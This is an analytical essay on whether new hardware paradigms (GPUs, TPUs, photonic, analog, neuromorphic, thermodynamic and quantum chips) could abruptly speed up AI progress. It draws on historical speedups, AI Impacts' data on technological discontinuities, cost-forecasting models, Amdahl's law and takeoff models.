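The GPU had overcome most of these problems before AI researchers adopted it. Video games had created a mass market for chips that perform the same operation on many numbers at once. Such chips also suit neural networks, because the calculations for all the neurons in a layer can run in parallel. In 2006, Kumar Chellapilla and colleagues at Microsoft reported that a GPU trained a network for reading documents about three to four times faster than a basic program on an ordinary processor. In 2007, Nvidia released CUDA, software that made its GPUs much easier to program for purposes other than graphics.

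Raina, Madhavan and Ng (2009), in *Large-scale Deep Unsupervised Learning using Graphics Processors*, reported much larger gains. They kept the network's parameters in the GPU's memory and loaded training examples in large batches, so that slow data transfers didn't cancel out the faster arithmetic. For large models, training ran up to 70 times faster than on a dual-core processor. A network with 100 million parameters took about a day to train instead of several weeks. For sparse coding, a different learning method, training ran only 5 to 15 times faster.

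A year later, Cireşan, Meier and colleagues (2010) used a GPU to train networks on handwritten digits in *Deep, Big, Simple Neural Nets for Handwritten Digit Recognition*. The main training calculations ran about 40 times faster than on an ordinary processor. The researchers used a decades-old training method, but the extra speed let them train larger networks on many more distorted copies of the training images. Their best network misread 0.35% of the test digits, a record at the time.

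These comparisons overstated the GPU's advantage. In *Debunking the 100X GPU vs. CPU Myth* (2010), Lee, Kim and colleagues at Intel carefully optimised 14 common calculations for both an Nvidia GPU and a four-core Intel processor. The GPU was only 2.5 times faster on average. Intel had an interest in this result, and the study did not test neural networks. Even so, much of a 40- or 70-fold speedup probably came from comparing well-tuned GPU code with less optimised code on a smaller processor.

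The decisive demonstration of GPUs rested on accuracy rather than a speed ratio. In 2012, Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton entered a network now known as AlexNet in a contest to recognise objects in photographs. They trained its 60 million parameters on 1.2 million images, using two gaming GPUs for five to six days. AlexNet's top five guesses missed the correct label for 15.3% of test images, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up. Any well-equipped laboratory could buy the same hardware and try to repeat the result.

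Most of the conditions for a sudden acceleration of AI were already in place. The chips were in mass production, the software existed, a suitable algorithm had been available since the 1980s, and the gain applied to the most computationally intensive part of training. Most of today's proposed rivals still lack several of these conditions.

### Google's TPU

Google designed its first Tensor Processing Unit (TPU) because it calculated in 2013 that it might have to double the capacity of its data centres if people used voice search for three minutes a day. The chip was running in those data centres by 2015, 15 months after the project began.

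Jouppi, Young and colleagues (2017) described the TPU in *In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit*. The chip was built around a grid of 65,536 small circuits, each of which multiplied two 8-bit numbers and added the result to a running sum. Data flowed between neighbouring circuits, so the chip rarely had to fetch the same number from memory twice. It could run trained networks but not train them, and it left out many features that general-purpose processors need.

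The team tested six programs that represented 95% of the neural-network work in Google's data centres. On average, the TPU was about 15 times faster than Nvidia's K80 GPU and about 29 times faster than an Intel server processor. It did 30 to 80 times more operations per unit of energy. These measurements on real work are much stronger evidence than a simulation or a peak speed.

The TPU's measured lead depended partly on the baseline, the K80, which used an older design and had no special support for 8-bit arithmetic. Google's programs also had to answer users within a few milliseconds, which prevented the GPU from processing large, efficient batches. Nvidia replied in 2017 that its newer P40, released the previous autumn, could handle twice as many requests as the TPU within a similar time limit. That was Nvidia's own comparison, but it suggests that a 15-fold lead over the incumbent lasted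 less than two years.

Google kept the TPU competitive by releasing new versions, starting in 2017 with one that could also train models. Its own services guaranteed demand for the chips, so it did not need to persuade others to switch. Google has since trained its Gemini models on TPUs, and in October 2025 Anthropic announced plans to use up to a million of them. The TPU clearly succeeded, but it competes with GPUs and has not replaced them.

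### A steeper trend instead of a jump

If GPUs suddenly accelerated AI, the effect should be visible in the computing power used to train notable models. Sevilla, Heim and colleagues examined 123 such models in *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (2022). Training compute doubled about every 20 months before 2010 and about every six months afterward, so its growth rate rose from about 1.5-fold to about fourfold a year.

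After the change, each year brought as much growth as 3.3 years had before. This is near the threshold of several years' progress in one year, but the faster growth continued year after year instead of arriving all at once. A thousandfold increase would have taken about 17 years at the old rate and took about five at the new one. The data around 2010 are too sparse to date the change precisely or rule out a small jump.

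A single laboratory that switched to GPUs could see a much more abrupt gain. At the earlier growth rate, a 70-fold speedup equaled about ten years of progress, although Intel's average of 2.5-fold equaled only about two. The field as a whole gained over several years because laboratories switched at different times and then gradually bought more chips.

Better GPUs explain only part of the faster growth. Hobbhahn and Besiroglu (2022) found in *Trends in GPU Price-Performance* that computing per dollar doubled about every two and a half years between 2006 and 2021, which is only about 1.3-fold a year. Most of the fourfold growth must have come from researchers using more chips for longer, which they did because larger models gave better results. The GPU made this possible, but a new chip would not cause a similar acceleration unless it also gave developers a reason to spend more.

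The experience with GPUs supports a moderate forecast. A new type of hardware can change AI's growth rate within a few years, even if no jump appears in the overall trend. [How often technologies jump in general is a separate question.]

### The hardware lottery

*The Hardware Lottery* (2020), by the computer scientist Sara Hooker, offers another explanation for why some rivals fail. Hooker uses the term for cases where a research idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than the alternatives. Neural networks lost out in this way for decades. In 2012, Google researchers used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that learned to recognise cats. Hooker notes that a year later, another team did the same kind of work with two processor cores and four GPUs.

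Researchers prefer methods that run fast on GPUs, and chip designers then optimise their next chips for those methods, which reinforces the preference. Hooker gives the example of capsule networks, an alternative design for recognising images. Their operations don't fit neatly into large matrix multiplications, so they ran slowly on existing chips and were harder to develop further.

A new machine may therefore look worse than it is. TrueNorth had to imitate networks designed for GPUs, and nobody knows how well spiking networks would perform after decades of similar investment. Thermodynamic chips have the same problem, because they best suit models that learn by random sampling, which most AI developers abandoned for networks trained by matrix multiplication.

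However, the argument should not make a forecaster much more optimistic about sudden change. A rival that needs its own algorithms can't succeed until people invent them, write the software and show that the results match those of existing models. The argument is also hard to test, since any failed machine might have succeeded with an algorithm that nobody found. If a new machine doesn't already run a competitive model, the forecast should include the years needed to develop one.

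### Photonic, analog, neuromorphic and thermodynamic chips today

The current rivals have produced some impressive demonstrations, but their claims rest on very different evidence.

| System | Claimed gain | Precision | Task | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lightmatter, photonic | No large gain over current GPUs | About 16 bits | Image, language and game-playing models | Working processor |
| Microsoft, analog optical | Over 100-fold in energy | 8 bits | Small image tasks, optimization | Projection from a small prototype |
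| Peking University, analog in-memory | 1,000-fold in speed, 100-fold in energy | 24 bits | Matrix equations | Estimate based on small chips |
| Mythic, analog in-memory | 100-fold in energy | 8 bits on earlier chips | Running trained models | Company claim |
| Intel Loihi 2, neuromorphic | 3-fold in speed, 2-fold in energy | 8-bit weights | Small language model | Preliminary test |
| Extropic, thermodynamic | 10,000-fold in energy | Random bits | Generating small images | Simulation |

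Of the two photonic systems, Lightmatter's has the stronger evidence but the more modest claim. Its processor, published in 2025, ran standard models without retraining and with nearly the accuracy of ordinary digital arithmetic. It performed 65.5 trillion operations a second using about 80 watts, or roughly 0.8 trillion operations per joule. Nvidia's H100, released in 2022, peaks at about 1.4 trillion 16-bit operations per joule. The number formats differ and the H100 rarely reaches its peak, but the photonic processor had no obvious energy advantage. Microsoft's optical computer may eventually do far better, but its prototype handled only 256 weights at a time, while leading AI models have many billions.

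Analog chips lose accuracy because small variations in their components change the answer. In October 2025, researchers at Peking University described a way to reduce these errors. One set of resistive memory circuits quickly finds a rough solution to a matrix equation, and another calculates the remaining error so that the chip can correct it over several rounds. The method reached 24-bit precision on 16-by-16 matrices. The researchers demonstrated it mainly in wireless communication, and training or running a language model does not mainly involve solving matrix equations.

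Intel's neuromorphic result is closer to mainstream AI. In 2025, researchers adapted a language model with 370 million parameters to the Loihi 2 chip, replacing most of its matrix multiplications with simpler operations. In early tests, it produced text up to three times faster than a comparable conventional model on a small GPU for mobile devices, using half the energy. The gain is believable for robots and sensors, but it does not show that the chip could compete in a data centre.

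Thermodynamic computing is the least mature of the four. Normal Computing, another start-up in this field besides Extropic, completed the design of a test chip in August 2025 and sent it for manufacture. The company is aiming for an energy saving of up to a thousandfold on certain sampling and linear-algebra tasks. A test chip is a step beyond simulation, but that saving is still a target.

No leading AI laboratory has announced that it trains or serves its main models on any of these chips. In 2019, OpenAI signed a non-binding agreement to buy $51 million of brain-inspired chips from the start-up Rain. Rain never delivered them at scale, and by 2025 it was trying to sell itself. In January 2026, OpenAI instead agreed to use a large amount of computing from Cerebras, whose unusually big chips are made of ordinary digital silicon.

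## How often technology trends jump

GPUs made AI's computing power grow faster without producing a clear jump. The research group AI Impacts studied how often other technologies jump, mainly to judge whether AI might advance abruptly. Its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, expanded until 2020) covers 38 trends in 21 areas, from ship sizes to the strength of chess programs.

### How AI Impacts found and measured jumps

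AI Impacts collected about 90 suggestions of possible jumps by asking on Facebook and Quora, offering a bounty, and searching Google Images for graphs with abrupt rises. The group warns that the resulting sample is probably "heavily skewed" towards large jumps (AI Impacts, 2019).

AI Impacts measured a jump by dividing the gain over the previous record by the earlier yearly rate of progress, then subtracting the years that had passed since that record. Suppose a record grew by two units a year and stood at 600 units five years ago. If a new machine reaches 800, the extra 200 units equal 100 years of progress at the earlier rate, so the jump is 95 years. AI Impacts counted jumps of at least ten years and called those of at least 100 years large. It called a jump "robust" if a researcher judged that it clearly broke with an established trend.

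| Kind of jump | Number of jumps | Trends with at least one | Share of the 38 trends |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 10 years | 88 | 20 | 53% |
| At least 10 years, robust | 20 | 16 | 42% |
| At least 100 years | 39 | 15 | 39% |
| At least 100 years, robust | 14 | 12 | 32% |

*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) attributes the 14 large robust jumps to ten events: the Pyramid of Djoser, the steamship Great Eastern, the first two transatlantic telegraph cables, the first non-stop transatlantic flight, the George Washington Bridge, the Paris Gun (a German long-range cannon), nuclear weapons, the intercontinental missile, and a ceramic superconductor discovered in 1987. Some of the 12 trends are closely related. The pyramid accounts for three of them, because AI Impacts tracked structure height in three ways.

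None of the ten events was in computing. AlexNet's error rate in 2012 was less than ten years ahead of the trend, though that trend rested on only two years of contest results. The most surprising result from chess programs between 1984 and 2018 was four years ahead of the trend. Three measures of telecommunications capacity also had no jump of ten years. But if each of these five trends had a 32% chance of a large robust jump, there would be about a 15% chance that none of them had one, so they are weak evidence that computing is unusually smooth. AI Impacts did not include the speed or price of computer chips.

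### How 32% and 0.1% fit together

Sevilla and Riedel cite this research in their quantum forecast as a guide to how often trends jump. They report robust jumps in 32% of trends and a 0.1% chance per trend per year. Both figures match the original, but Sevilla and Riedel don't mention that the figures cover only jumps of at least 100 years' progress. A much smaller jump would be enough to make a forecast for the 2030s wrong.

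The 32% figure is the share of trends with at least one large robust jump anywhere in their recorded history. To get the yearly rate, AI Impacts divided the number of these jumps in each trend by the number of years the trend covered, then averaged the results over comparable trends. At 0.1% a year, a trend followed for 370 years would have a 31% chance of at least one jump. Many of the records are at least that long, so the two figures are consistent. Over ten years, the same rate gives a 1% chance.

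The estimated rate depends heavily on the averaging method. When AI Impacts instead divided the total number of discontinuities by the total number of years covered, it got about 0.02% a year, because a few records include thousands of years with hardly any data.

For computing, 100 years is also an extreme threshold. At 49% a year, chip performance per dollar would grow by a factor of about 200 quadrillion in a century. Even Extropic's claimed gain, if it applied to cost, would equal only 23 years of growth. The ten-year threshold, a 54-fold gain, is much more relevant to the claims companies make.

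### Problems with the sample and the measures

AI Impacts looked for trends that seemed likely to contain jumps, so it treats its rates as a loose upper bound. The essay *A prior for technological discontinuities* separately lists "big" jumps in 12 of 50 technologies. It assumes that a third of these would count as large and robust after closer study, which would make the share 8%, a quarter of AI Impacts' figure.

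The size of a jump also depends on which curve is fitted to the earlier data and what is measured. The Great Eastern was about 400 years ahead of an exponential trend in ship size, but only 11 to 13 years ahead of a hyperbolic one, which fits the earlier ships better. Nuclear weapons were about 7,000 years ahead of trend in energy per unit of weight, but they were not clearly a cheaper way to make an explosion. The first transatlantic cable was over 2,000 years ahead of trend for a 140-character message, though a ship was faster for messages of more than about 1,400 words.

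Jumps were much rarer in measures close to what users wanted. AI Impacts distinguished measures of overall performance from measures of "features", which are desirable but not the main purpose of a technology.

| Type of measure | Trends | Jumps of at least 10 years | Trends with a jump of at least 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product features, such as ship size | 16 | 73 | 11 |
| Technical features, such as light intensity | 8 | 8 | 3 |
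| Product performance, such as cotton cleaned per worker per day | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| Other | 8 | 5 | 1 |

Six performance trends are too few to show that large jumps in performance don't happen. Still, a jump in a feature is a poor sign of a jump in usefulness. The steamship Great Eastern never filled its cargo holds and lost money for years, and the first transatlantic telegraph cable failed after about a month. The number of qubits in a machine and the energy a chip uses per operation are features, while the cost of training a model to a given level of ability is closer to performance.

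Some jumps were predictable. Early aircraft were no faster than ocean liners, but their speed was growing more quickly. They couldn't compete on the Atlantic route until they had the range to cross it, and by then they were about four times as fast as the ships. Grace argues that anyone watching rockets could have foreseen the missile jump in the same way. A quantum computer that is useless below its break-even size could produce a similar jump, so a forecaster should track how fast such machines are improving and how far they are from that size.

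A jump was often the start of faster growth. Fifteen of the 38 trends had a sharp change in growth rate, and in 14 of them at least one such change coincided with a jump. The record temperature for superconductors rose by 0.41 degrees per year before the 1987 discovery and by 5.7 degrees per year afterwards. A forecaster who sees a real jump in computing should therefore consider raising the expected growth rate as well as the current level.

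### How well past costs predict future costs

Economists and physicists have tested whether technologies keep improving at their past rates. In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013) compared several rules for forecasting the costs of 62 technologies. They tested the rules on costs that were already known, using only earlier data for each forecast. One rule, a generalised form of Moore's law, has costs fall by a fixed percentage each year. Another, Wright's law, has them fall by a fixed percentage each time cumulative production doubles.

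Wright's law did best, but Moore's law was close behind because production usually grew exponentially, which makes the two rules nearly equivalent. Nagy and colleagues found that the square root of the logarithmic error grew by about 0.025 for each year of the horizon, so the error grew at an increasing rate. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) points out that Wright's law also needs a production forecast. A machine that nobody has yet manufactured has no production record on which to base one.

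Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, worked out how wide the error band should be. They treated the logarithm of cost as a random walk with a steady downward drift, in which each year's surprise permanently shifts the path. They then tested this model on 53 improving technologies, with over 6,000 forecasts up to 20 years ahead. The standard deviation of the forecast error, in natural logarithms, is approximately

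*K* × √(*A* / (1 + θ²)), where *A* = −2θ + (1 + 2(*m* − 1)θ/*m* + θ²) × (τ + τ²/*m*).

Here τ is the forecast horizon in years, *m* is the number of past yearly changes in the data, and *K* is the typical deviation of a yearly change from the trend. The parameter θ measures how much of one year's surprise carries over into the next, and a value of 0.63 fitted the errors well. The τ term comes from surprises accumulating over time, and the τ²/*m* term comes from uncertainty about the true trend, so long forecasts are much less reliable when the record is short.

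The cost of a transistor fell by an average of 39% a year, a drift of −0.50 in logarithms, with *K* = 0.24 and *m* = 37. For a forecast five years ahead, *A* is 13.6 and the standard deviation is 0.75 in logarithms. The median forecast is a 12-fold fall in cost, and the range of two standard deviations either side extends from that figure divided by 4.5 to that figure multiplied by 4.5.

| Years ahead | Middle forecast of the fall in cost | Approximate 95% band |
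|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6-fold | 1.0 to 2.7-fold |
| 5 | 12-fold | 2.7 to 55-fold |
| 10 | 150-fold | 15 to 1,500-fold |

AI chips have recently improved more slowly than this. Their performance per dollar has grown 49% a year, which would give a 7.3-fold gain over five years. Applying the transistor error band gives a range of 1.6-fold to 33-fold, with about a one-in-three chance that mainstream chips will improve more than tenfold. A new machine that is ten times better than today's chips could easily have no advantage left after five years. The true uncertainty is larger, because the 49% rate comes from only a few years of data. A real hundredfold advantage would probably survive, so the main doubt about a claim that large is whether the machine will work as promised.

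Under Farmer and Lafond's model, a thousandfold improvement in one year has almost no chance of happening, since it would be about 26 standard deviations from the transistor trend. Forecasters should not take that literally, because the model doesn't separately account for a completely new technology. But Farmer and Lafond found little evidence that extreme errors were more common than the model predicted, even though some of the trends in their data did change. Large jumps in cost therefore seem to be rare among technologies with a long price record. Most of the 53 technologies they studied were chemicals, and only four were hardware.

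Extrapolation has also worked fairly well for established technologies in more recent tests. *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (2024) reviews one in which researchers fitted Moore's law to processor data from 1970 to 2014. All the transistor counts from 2014 to 2018 fell within the predicted range. In another test, on six energy technologies, costs generally fell faster than both experts and statistical models had predicted. Farmer and Lafond had found a slight error in the opposite direction at long horizons, so forecasters have no good reason to adjust every forecast up or down.

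### The record of long-range technology forecasts

Forecasts of particular inventions have a mixed record. *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) tests whether events happened near the predicted date. *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) reports how ten senior US Army scientists judged forecasts from the 1990s about 2020. *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* (Albright, 2002) reviews 100 innovations that Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener called very likely in 1967.

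| Source | Horizon | Judged correct |
|---|---|---|
| Fye and colleagues | 1 to 10 years | 38–39% |
| Fye and colleagues | 11 years or more | 14% |
| Kott and Perconti | 20 to 30 years | 76% |
| Albright | 33 years | Under 50% |

The gap between 14% and 76% comes mostly from different definitions of a correct forecast. Fye and colleagues required the event to occur within 30% of the forecast horizon, so a 20-year forecast could be at most six years early or late. Kott and Perconti accepted any technology that existed by 2020 in any developed country, even as a tested prototype, and they gave partial credit. By their standard, a working quantum computer would make a forecast correct even if nobody had a use for it. Kott and Perconti also did not count important technologies that the forecasters had missed.

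Computing forecasts were more accurate than most. About 80% of Albright's computing and communications forecasts were correct, and Kott and Perconti found 87% accuracy for information technologies compared with 65% for physical ones. Fye and colleagues found computing and robotics forecasts more accurate, and saw no general tendency to predict events too early or too late. Albright attributed the accuracy of computing forecasts to the steady trends of falling cost and rising capability that computers were already on in 1967. If so, the good record applies more to established computing technology than to a new paradigm, which has no such trend.

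Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, concluded that these studies teach little about how far to trust long-range forecasts. Many old predictions were too vague to judge. For example, whether a 1964 prediction of a "central data storage facility with wide access" by 1991 came true depends on how many users count as wide access. Forecasters rarely gave probabilities, and most studies didn't compare the forecasts with those of a simple method, so a high score might only mean that the questions were easy. Muehlhauser had commissioned a larger study from Mullins, one of Fye's co-authors, that was meant to check at least 400 forecasts. He found the results, published in *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins 2018), hard to learn from for some of the same reasons.

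### When to use the broad record

AI Impacts' data can help estimate how likely a trend is to jump for any reason, including an invention that nobody has announced. The counts of quantum algorithms, advantage experiments and rival chips cover only claims people have made.

A rough but reasonable starting estimate is a 1% to 4% chance of a jump of at least ten years in chip performance per dollar over the next decade. AI Impacts found 20 robust jumps of at least ten years, compared with 14 of at least 100 years, so scaling up the 0.1% annual rate for the larger jumps gives about 0.14% a year, or 1.4% over a decade. Recent history gives a similar result. Nine events since 1900 caused robust jumps, in 21 areas of technology. If AI Impacts had followed every area for 120 years, the rate would be about 0.36% a year, or 3.5% over a decade, though only two of the nine events came after 1960. Because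 the sample is biased, the 1% to 4% range is more likely to be too high than too low.

A forecaster should prefer the narrow counts when a claim specifies a mechanism and similar claims have a track record. The history of bridges and ships doesn't help predict whether a classical algorithm will catch up with a quantum one. The broad rate is more useful for a question about the whole trend, or when the narrow class has very few cases. It also helps forecasters avoid reading too much into a count of zero, such as the finding that none of the 33 rival devices became mainstream.

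Forecasters should not multiply the two rates. If a forecaster has already estimated a photonic chip's chances from the record of similar chips, multiplying that estimate by the 1% to 4% rate would count the rarity of success twice.

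## From faster hardware to faster AI

A chip a thousand times faster does not make AI progress a thousand times faster, because some of the work of building AI would be as slow as before and research depends on more than computing. The effect also depends on how much of the research AI systems are doing when the chip arrives.

### Amdahl's law

In 1967 the computer designer Gene Amdahl pointed out that the part of a job nobody has improved limits the gain for the whole job. If a machine does a share *p* of the work *s* times faster, the whole job runs faster by a factor of

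1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*).

If a new machine does half the work in a job a thousand times faster, the whole job runs 1.998 times as fast. An infinitely fast machine would raise that only to 2. To make the whole job a hundred times faster, the machine has to speed up at least 99% of the work.

A training run includes many kinds of arithmetic, moving data between chips, and recovering from failures. Google's AlphaEvolve, a system in which language models propose programs and automatic tests select the best, sped up one matrix multiplication routine by 23% on average, which shortened the training of Google's Gemini models by 1%. By Amdahl's formula, the routine took up about 5% of the training time, so even an infinitely fast version would have saved no more than that.

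The same limit applies to inference, which means running a trained model. Suppose a coding agent spends 60% of its time generating text and 40% waiting for tests and websites. A chip that is 1,000 times faster would let it finish its tasks 2.5 times faster. A research experiment that is 70% computing and 30% preparation and interpretation would finish 3.3 times faster. These shares are illustrative, but a company that promises faster AI should be able to supply the real ones.

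John Gustafson objected in 1988 that Amdahl's law assumes the job stays the same size, when users often choose bigger jobs once they get faster machines. If half of a run becomes a thousand times faster, a developer could keep the run the same length and do a thousand times more of the accelerated work. Something like this happened with GPUs, which researchers used to train larger networks rather than to finish small ones sooner. But a bigger job helps only if the other half of the work doesn't grow too, and a larger model usually requires moving more data as well as doing more arithmetic.

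### How takeoff models treat computing power

Tom Davidson's compute-centric model, published in 2023, is one of the most detailed attempts to forecast takeoff. Davidson assumes that AI's abilities depend on the effective compute used in training. Takeoff begins when AI can do 20% of the cognitive tasks in the economy and ends when it can do all of them. Effective compute grows as developers spend more and as chips and algorithms improve. As AI takes over more tasks, it adds to the research on chips and algorithms, which makes effective compute grow faster. A new computing paradigm would enter this model as more computing per dollar.

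*Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025), from the research organisation Forethought, later split the feedback into three loops: AI that improves software, AI that designs better chips, and AI and robots that build more chips. The table gives the paper's rough estimates for each loop by itself.

| Loop | Main delay | Chance that progress keeps accelerating | Room to increase effective compute |
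|---|---|---|---|
| Software | About 3 months to train a new model | 50% | 10¹²-fold |
| Chip technology | Many months to adapt factories and make the chips | 65% | 10⁶-fold |
| Chip production | Years to build new factories | 80% | 10⁵-fold using energy captured on Earth |

Progress keeps accelerating if each doubling of research input more than doubles the output. For software, Davidson and colleagues cite an estimate of 1.2 doublings of output per doubling of input, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6, so progress may or may not keep accelerating. Their percentages leave out regulation, conflict and other human obstacles.

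New paradigms matter most to the last column of the chip technology row. Davidson and colleagues think the current paradigm can improve only about a hundredfold more. The remaining factor of 10,000 in the millionfold improvement would bring chips close to Landauer's limit, the minimum energy that physics requires for erasing a bit. Reversible computers, which avoid erasing bits, might go further. So a forecaster could doubt every current announcement and still expect a new paradigm to matter eventually.

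The delays depend on whether existing factories can make the new machine. These factories can start printing a new chip design within weeks, but Davidson and colleagues estimate that making as many AI chips as already exist takes about 12 months. If the factories could make a chip in volume that did the work of a thousand current ones, they could double the world's AI computing in about nine hours of production. A chip that needed its own factories would take years to spread, however good it was.

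### The effect of a one-off gain

Davidson and colleagues estimate that effective compute has recently grown tenfold a year, and they equate a thousandfold increase with one "GPT-sized" jump, such as the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4. A thousandfold hardware gain that applied to all AI computation would therefore equal three years of progress at that rate, or one such jump.

Suppose AI needs 10,000 times more effective compute to get from the start of takeoff to the end. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, takeoff takes four years. The table shows how much sooner takeoff would end if a new machine arrived at once and everything else stayed the same.

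| Share of the work sped up | 10-fold machine: total gain | Time saved | 1,000-fold machine: total gain | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8-fold | 3 months | 2.0-fold | 4 months |
| 90% | 5.3-fold | 9 months | 9.9-fold | 12 months |
| 99% | 9.2-fold | 12 months | 91-fold | 24 months |
| 100% | 10-fold | 12 months | 1,000-fold | 36 months |

A machine that does 90% of the work a thousand times faster saves no more time than one that does all of it ten times faster. Raising the share from 90% to 99% saves another year. A forecaster should therefore ask what share of the work the machine handles before debating the claimed speedup. If effective compute is now growing faster than tenfold a year, as Epoch AI's latest figures for training compute suggest, all these savings are somewhat smaller.

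The table leaves out feedback, which could make the gain much more valuable. Once AI systems do most AI research, extra computing can run more of these AI researchers and more of their experiments. Economists disagree about how well researchers and experiments can replace each other. If experiments are essential, a huge number of AI researchers will soon be waiting for chips, but a shortage of chips matters less if clever researchers can learn as much from fewer or smaller experiments. Data from AI companies have not settled this. In 2025, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu found that computing and research labour could easily replace each other in one version of their analysis, but not in another, which assumed that useful experiments have to grow along with the largest models.

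Suppose a new machine can run trained models a thousand times more cheaply but cannot train them or run experiments. It then provides a thousand times as many AI researchers but no more experiments. If research input is the harmonic mean of the two, which treats them as poor substitutes, research input only doubles. (With equal weights, this is Amdahl's law again.) If it is the geometric mean, which treats them as better substitutes, research input rises 32-fold. A machine that is a thousand times better at both raises research input a thousandfold in either case. The disagreement about how well researchers and experiments substitute for each other therefore matters a great deal for a specialised chip, such as Mythic's, but hardly at all for a general one.

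Progress keeps accelerating only if each further doubling of research yields enough, and a one-off gain, even from a general machine, does not change that yield. If the yield is too low, AI research speeds up briefly and then slows down again. Training runs and chip production also take time. Davidson and colleagues consider a takeoff within minutes, hours or days very unlikely, and note that takeoff lasts months in a model of this kind even with very aggressive assumptions. But those assumptions do not include a machine that makes every training run a thousand times faster, and such a machine would remove one of their main reasons for expecting a delay.

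### Is quantum computing only an accelerator?

Sevilla and Moreno (2019) argued in *Implications of Quantum Computing for Artificial Intelligence Alignment Research* that AI researchers can treat a quantum computer as a "black box accelerator". In their view, quantum computing has helped people solve problems they had already defined precisely, but has not shown them how to define new ones. They therefore expected it to produce a compute overhang, a surplus of computing power that existing methods can suddenly use, rather than a comparable surplus of new ideas. They labelled the argument exploratory. Jaime Sevilla also co-authored the 2020 forecast of quantum timelines.

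A surplus could still change AI. Sevilla and Moreno worried that it would make some currently inefficient methods practical, and that these might be harder to understand or less safe. They also noted that nobody can efficiently read the state of a quantum computer while it is running, which would make a quantum AI system harder to monitor.

Others have argued in online debates about takeoff that a very fast takeoff is nearly certain if quantum computers ever become practical for AI. An exponential speedup would let developers train far larger models, and the speedup would grow with the size of the problem instead of staying at a fixed factor.

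The evidence since 2019 partly supports Sevilla and Moreno. None of the quantum algorithms among the 14 proposals counted led to a new kind of leading AI model. But the word "accelerator" is too generous, because it suggests that a quantum computer speeds up whatever people run on it. The known speedups depend on particular structure in the problem, and Zhao and colleagues' method saves memory rather than time. Sevilla and Moreno also cited warnings that quantum machine learning might be useless in practice because of the conditions it requires.

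They also separated computing power from ideas too sharply. Tang found a much faster classical recommendation algorithm by studying a quantum one, so quantum research produced a new method for ordinary computers. Extra computing power can also lead to new ideas. GPUs only sped up computation, but that let researchers discover how well large neural networks worked.

The prediction of a nearly certain fast takeoff fails for a different reason. Quantum computers could count as "practical for AI" without having much effect on takeoff. AI companies might routinely use them to produce chemistry data, or to help adapt a language model, as the team in Hefei did. Anyone betting on this question should specify what share of the training work the quantum computer does.

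If quantum computers instead sped up nearly all of training exponentially, the prediction would be much more reasonable. The speedup would have to cover nearly all of it because even an unlimited speedup on 90% of the work makes the whole only ten times faster, which is worth a year in the example above. No known quantum algorithm speeds up anywhere near that much of modern training. Forecasters should therefore take the probability they would give the prediction if such a speedup existed and multiply it by the probability of the speedup itself, which is very low.

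People easily overestimate the need for a quantum computer. In the discussion below Sevilla (2019), *Implications of Quantum Computing for Artificial Intelligence alignment research (ABRIDGED)*, a reader proposed using a quantum computer to predict how hundreds of similar AI agents would behave. Moreno replied that it would be simpler to run the agents on GPUs and take a sample, though a quantum computer might give a quadratic speedup in the precision of the estimate.

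Quantum computers could also help AI indirectly. Sevilla and Moreno asked whether using them to simulate materials better might improve ordinary chips. If so, the first large benefit of quantum computing for AI could be improvements to the conventional chips it competes with.

### When AI does the research

The success rates in the earlier sections mostly come from years when people did nearly all the research. If AI can now find in weeks what used to take people decades, those rates may be out of date. This objection is serious, and the 2026 results make it much stronger than it was a year earlier.

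*Discovering formally verified quantum programs with AI* (Shirobokov, Jaderberg et al., 2026) describes how teams of AI agents at Google redesigned quantum programs. Researchers wrote an exact specification of each task in the proof language Lean. The agents, which ran on Gemini 4, then proposed programs and proved that they were correct and how many computing resources they would need. The proofs are essential because no classical computer can run most of these programs to test them, and no existing quantum computer is large enough to do so.

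The table measures computing requirements as the number of logical qubits multiplied by the number of T gates, which are resource-intensive on error-corrected machines. The last column compares the new requirement with the planned capacity of IBM's Starling (200 logical qubits and 100 million operations), as if every operation could be a T gate.

| Task | Earlier cost | New cost | Reduction | Multiple of Starling's capacity |
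|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arcsine, a mathematical routine | Over 1.08 × 10⁸ | 3.70 × 10⁵ | Over 290-fold | Far below 1 |
| Energy levels of a drug-metabolising enzyme | 1.09 × 10¹² | 4.37 × 10¹¹ | 2.5-fold | 22 |
| Slowing of particles in fusion fuel, per run | 5.42 × 10¹⁵ | 4.59 × 10¹⁴ | 11.8-fold | 23,000 |
| Motion of a light-sensitive molecule | 4.98 × 10¹⁵ | 6.06 × 10¹⁴ | 8.2-fold | 30,000 |

The fusion result came from a real change of method. The earlier program had to allow for physically impossible arrangements in which many electrons occupy the same place. The agents moved part of the calculation onto a spatial grid, where at most two electrons can share a point, and used that limit to reduce the computation. The new program needs 12.8 times fewer steps, though each step uses 1.4 times as many T gates.

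Shirobokov and colleagues also tested parallel search, in which a quantum computer checks several candidates at once. The agents reduced the expected number of rounds by up to 1.22-fold for finding one marked item and 2.57-fold for finding all of them. These gains improve on Grover's search algorithm, but the speedup remains quadratic. If a 2.57-fold gain applied to the annealing example that breaks even after 880 years, breaking even would still take about 130 years.

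The 290-fold figure is the least relevant to AI. Arcsine is a routine for loading numbers into a quantum state, and other algorithms, including those for linear systems, use it as one step among many. By Amdahl's law, cutting its resource use 290-fold helps a program only to the extent that arcsine accounts for the program's total resource use. The published baseline also dated from 2018, so it may have been easy to beat. The enzyme calculation, which specialists had improved repeatedly, gained much less.

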